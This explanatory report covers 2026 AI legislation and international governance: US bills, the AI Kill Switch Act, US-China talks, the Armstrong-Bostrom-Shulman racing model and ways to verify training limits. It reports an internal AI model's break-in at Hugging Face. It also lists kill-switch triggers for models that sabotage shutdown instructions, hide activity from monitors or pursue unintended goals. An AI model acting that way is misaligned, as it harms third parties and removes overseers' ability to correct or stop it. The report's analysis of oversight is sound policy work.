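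After the November elections, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals appeared. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and they released a full draft about two weeks later. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. All four proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI.

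| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | One Republican, one Democrat | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Who checks the models | Licensed private auditors | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a release | Only a court, after a violation | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block a model |
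| State laws | Displaced for three years if they govern model development | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three newer bills. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release. A rule that applied only at release would have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. The limit on improvement would be hard to enforce without a reliable way to measure it, which METR's scale has not always provided.

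SAFE's sponsors also want developers to be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then claim damages without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in. The June draft left ordinary liability law in place for developers but protected auditors from claims over models they had audited, which would give auditors less reason to be thorough. The revised FRONTIER Act adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors but sets no binding federal safety standards.

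The bills' sponsors disagree about who should do the testing. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act, thinks a market of competing private verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, points out that somebody would have to build this market from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to do the testing itself, faster and more independently. But CAISI would first need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

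### A switch for emergencies

The other bill of 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their models, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary could do so after unintended behaviour by a model caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The secretary could also act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid what it was doing from monitors, or pursued a goal its developer never intended. Several 2026 incidents might have met these conditions, although almost none fit the definitions in the state laws.

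Adam Thierer, who made the general case for permissionless innovation, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to use such a power in time to stop an intrusion. The dates in July support him, since OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents eight days after it ended. By then, an order from Washington could only have prevented the next one. Thierer also fears "a false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. That is possible, but OpenAI has adopted stricter monitoring rules than either SB 53 or the Illinois law requires.

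### The votes after November

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question covered both rogue agents and electricity bills, so it is only a rough measure of support for safety rules.

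Opponents can hold up most bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The president can veto a bill that Congress passes, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The table assumes that everyone votes and that no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
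| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, because several Republican senators already want to act. He expects overriding a veto to be very hard unless Congress weakens the bill. Some modest measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches, might still get enough Republican votes. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, supports a kill switch. Congress could also put money for CAISI into the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

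Committee jurisdiction is another obstacle. The June draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed it, so its drafters split it up. One remedy would be a special committee on AI. In October Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled one out, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. As of 4 December, AP had found no agreement on a new Senate committee or on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

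Campaign money has become less one-sided. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation, reported no new donations in its last filing before the elections. They describe groups that favour safety rules as a major source of funds. One of these groups received $1 million from Amodei himself in July, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Members of Congress who support AI rules may therefore have less to fear from industry money than they did in 2025, at least until the much more expensive election of 2028.

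Wiblin thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in would change Trump's mind or produce two-thirds majorities. He wants people to draft good laws now so that Congress has them ready. Congress can act fast after a disaster, as it did with the Patriot Act.

### The earliest dates

Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote in December 2026, but there is no agreement on the main points, so it is safer to use January as the starting point when estimating how long a law will take.

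The first date column below assumes that Congress passes a bill in three months, which would be very fast, and that Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The next allows nine months, about as long as SB 53 took in California. The last assumes that Trump's vetoes hold until he leaves office in January 2029 and that his successor signs a bill that April.

Hashim and colleagues give the phase-in period for SAFE. The other phase-in periods are assumptions based on Illinois, which allowed about six months for incident reports and 18 months for audits. MONITOR gets the longer period because the regulator would need approved verifiers before it could approve any models.

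| Rule | Phase-in | Signed April 2027 | Signed October 2027 | Signed April 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, incident reports | 6 months (assumed) | October 2027 | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, incident reports | 6 months (assumed) | October 2027 | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| MONITOR Act, approval before release | 18 months (assumed) | October 2028 | April 2029 | October 2030 |
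| SAFE AI Act, emergency halts | Almost none | April 2027 | October 2027 | April 2029 |
| SAFE AI Act, most other duties | 18 months | October 2028 | April 2029 | October 2030 |

In the fastest case, SAFE's main duties would have a rule delay of about 22 months from the November outline, half the EU's delay for general-purpose models. Hashim and colleagues still call the 18-month phase-in a "very, very long wait". The phase-in alone is as long as the entire delay for the hypothetical reporting duty, during which time horizons grow by a factor of 6 to 23. Congress could shorten it, but CAISI has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can test anything. If an early spending bill funded CAISI, that work could begin while Congress was still debating the rest.

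The Commerce secretary could use the emergency power from the start, but government evaluators might not be inside the companies for another 18 months. Until then, the secretary would have to rely on developers' voluntary reports, reports required by state laws, or a victim noticing the attack, as Hugging Face did.

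## Attempts at agreement between governments, 2023 to December 2026

AI-assisted attacks cross borders, so a government that regulates only its own developers only partly protects its people. None of the bills before Congress would limit what a Chinese developer does inside China, and the Chinese government has no say over how OpenAI trains its models. Since November 2023, governments have agreed to a series of texts on AI, but nearly all of them are not legally binding.

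### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to meet again, which would be easy for any government to do. The most lasting result was the scientific review that became Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*.

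The Seoul summit six months later is best known for the pledges companies made there. Later hosts gave safety less attention. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text dealt too little with national security and left unclear how global governance would work in practice.

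The United States did endorse the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, along with about 90 other countries and international organisations. The declaration was entirely voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI through wider access to computing power and training for workers. Over the course of the summits, the declarations had gained signatories but lost most of the content that a frontier developer might have objected to.

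### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the only one of these texts with legal force. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. A country that joins must ensure that its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain if the systems harm them.

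The convention exempts most of what matters for frontier AI. It doesn't cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall under the research exemption. Each country can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

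The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory had ratified it a year after it opened for signature. Even in force, it would have no inspectors or fines, and members would mainly report to one another.

### The United Nations and the call for red lines

In August 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI each year but can't recommend particular policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. The resolution scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and gave them no power to adopt rules. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted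 against.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that nobody should do with AI, and to enforce the agreement robustly. The organisers gave examples of possible bans, such as on letting AI control the launch of nuclear weapons or releasing a system that can copy itself without human approval.

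The call gave governments 15 months to reach an agreement, while the quickest of the weapons treaties had taken three and a half years. By 4 December 2026, with 27 days left, they had not reached one. The call also set out principles without detailed rules. An agreement would still have to define self-copying, for example, in a way that excluded a cloud company's ordinary backup software.

The American government opposes global regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. According to VOA, President Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that "we have to watch"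 the technology.

### China's rules and China's pace

China can regulate AI services quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later, in August. The regulator could issue the rules with a few other ministries, without a vote in the legislature. It also narrowed the draft after companies objected.

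A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration first. A February 2024 technical standard describes the assessment in unusual detail. The company tests its model on a bank of at least 500 questions that it should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A third party can easily check whether it does. But a model can pass while answering one forbidden question in 20. That may be good enough for political censorship, though it would be far too lax for instructions on making nerve gas.

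These rules mainly cover what the public sees. They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered a break-in by an internal model. Later rules required labels on AI-generated content. IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, bringing AI into national law for the first time and calling for ethical guidelines and risk assessments.

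Chinese leaders endorse human control of AI but have not publicly offered to slow its development. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In September 2026, China's government welcomed talks with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). China also has less access to advanced chips, so a freeze at today's level would favour the United States, and the Soviet Union had a similar reason to distrust the Baruch Plan.

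### An incident channel without a definition

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Talks resumed in 2026, after new American models had shown how good AI was becoming at hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads them for the United States. In May he said he doubted there would be talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

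Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts a session during trade talks in September as the two countries' first AI dialogue. Less than a week after those talks, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Stan reports that the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which begins to define the incidents but leaves much to the judgment of the government deciding whether to send an alert.

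In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The channel was apparently not yet in place, because Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries were establishing it. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

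Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng have therefore chaired at least one session of the dialogue, in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gives 27 November as the confirmed date of the next session. It is unclear whether that session took place.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting contained this agreement.

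The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike, a question any written version would have to answer. An officer who has to confirm 100 targets in an hour gets 36 seconds for each, so even the stricter rule might involve very little human judgment.

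Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An outsider watching a drone strike can't see whether a person or a program chose the target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. He also said there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war, and that governments should work these out before they suffer terrible harm.

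The understanding goes further than its predecessor, the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement also covers one of the suggested red lines, though nobody can inspect compliance with it either. The US and Chinese governments seem to prefer dealing with each other. In February 2026, both stayed out of a declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad reports that China has since joined the Netherlands in supporting UN work on the subject.

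Meanwhile, the rivalry over chips got worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports Bessent's view that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough at the summit and describes Xi's unusual warmth as an attempt to stop further export controls.

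### Why racing teams cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

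In one example, two teams each have a skill that is a random number between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. Each values winning safely at 1 and everything else at 0, so losing is as bad for it as a disaster. If both choose *s* = 1, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive. Once both have reached *s* = 0.5, neither gains from a further cut. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

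With *n* such teams, each chooses *s* = 1/*n*, because no team has much chance of winning without a gamble.

| Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Average risk if each knows its own skill, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has to take bigger risks to stay in the race, which leaves stronger teams less room for caution. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can set its safety level, *s*, only as high as its lead. A lead of 0.5 allows *s* = 0.5, while a lead of 0.02 means a 98% chance of disaster. The average risk in the table is the same whether teams know only their own skill or everyone's, but when skill is public, nearly all the danger comes from close races.

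The race is safer when losing matters less to the teams. If each team values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, the risk with two fully informed teams falls from 67% to 42%. The race is also safer when skill affects the outcome more than corner-cutting does, because the best team can then win without taking risks.

The real race differs from the model in ways that mostly make it less deadly. Several developers sell AI models of similar ability, and being first has not yet let any of them take the whole market. They also compete repeatedly, so a company can learn from an accident, as OpenAI did in July. The model leaves out governments, which can punish a careless team. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each cut to safety adds. Real developers may underestimate that danger, which would make the real race more deadly. The model's percentages depend on all these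 assumptions, so only the direction of each effect is of much use.

The model also gives teams a reason to break an agreement secretly. Suppose two teams promise each other to keep *s* at 0.8, and one knows it is 0.2 behind in skill. If both keep the promise, that team loses. If it secretly cuts its *s* to just under 0.6, it wins, with a nearly 60% chance that its AI is safe. The leader can expect this, so it is unlikely to keep its own promise unless it can check the other team's *s*.

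### Checking a limit on training

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with chips and the computation they can do. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, one chip therefore performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Including cooling and other equipment, it needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts.

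| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The first of these needs as much electricity as a small town, and the last would fit in an ordinary office building, so a treaty that bans only the largest runs is much easier to check than a stricter one. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed a strict treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

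Each government would start by declaring its advanced chips, with their serial numbers and locations. Inspectors could compare the list with factory and sales records and visit randomly chosen sites to count the chips. They could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Nvidia built software of this kind in late 2025, but customers don't have to install it.

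The main thing a government could hide is chips that left the records before the agreement. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is more than four times the number of chips needed for the largest run in the table, though smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners. China is also making its own chips, in factories whose records foreigners can't see. Rented chips raise a different problem, because China and Malaysia may each expect the other to declare a Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese company.

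Satellites can already spot large data centres from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity records can confirm how much power they use. A government determined to cheat could split a training run among many small sites or put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Splitting a run makes training slower, but developers are getting better at it.

The last and hardest step is to check what the declared chips are doing. In a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves copies of its model at regular intervals during training, along with the data it used. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether they get the same result. If 50 of 1,000 recorded segments are false and inspectors check 60, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

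Inspectors would also have to account for the chips' remaining time. A site with 100,000 H100s could use a third of them to do a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days. The owner will claim that the other chips were answering customers' questions, which looks much the same as training from outside the building. To tell them apart, inspectors would need devices on the chips or on the cables between them. They would also need a way to rerun segments of the computation without copying the model, which is the developer's most valuable secret.

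*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. Several weak checks together may be enough, since a cheat would have to evade all of them. But Baker and colleagues found that many of the devices don't exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. Governments could already use satellites, sales records, spies, informants and ordinary inspections. These might expose an enormous secret data centre but would probably miss a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

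An agreed limit would also have to fall over time as training becomes more efficient, and each reduction would make cheating easier to hide.

### A treaty or a narrow deal

Most of the record supports the view that a treaty is out of reach in time. The Council of Europe's treaty exempted defence, most research and much of the private sector, and still received no ratifications in its first year. A treaty that limited training would require far more of governments, including inspections that neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of accepting. The American government also rejects global rules on principle. A disaster could quickly change these positions, but the devices for monitoring compliance would still be untested.

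Narrow agreements between two rivals have sometimes come much faster. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August. That summer, after years of failed talks, they also took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They managed it by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't check without inspectors on each other's territory. The treaty was in force by October.

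The incident channel could follow the same pattern, since it needs no inspectors. The two governments would have to write down what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and who answers the call. Their armed forces already hold regular talks on preventing accidents. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress on a military memorandum about accident prevention, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

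Getting the information may be the harder part. The US government can't warn China about a break-in that no company has reported to it, and no federal law yet requires such a report. China is somewhat better placed, because it has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. A government may also prefer to keep quiet about an incident that reveals what its best models can do.

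Governments could also agree on testing before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce the same tests on its own companies, without foreign inspectors in its laboratories. China could add dangerous abilities to the assessment it already requires for AI services offered to the public, but the United States would first need a law such as MONITOR or SAFE. The arrangement would still depend on trust, because neither government could check whether the other had run the tests. Each would have less reason to cheat, though, if it wanted the tests anyway to protect its own people.
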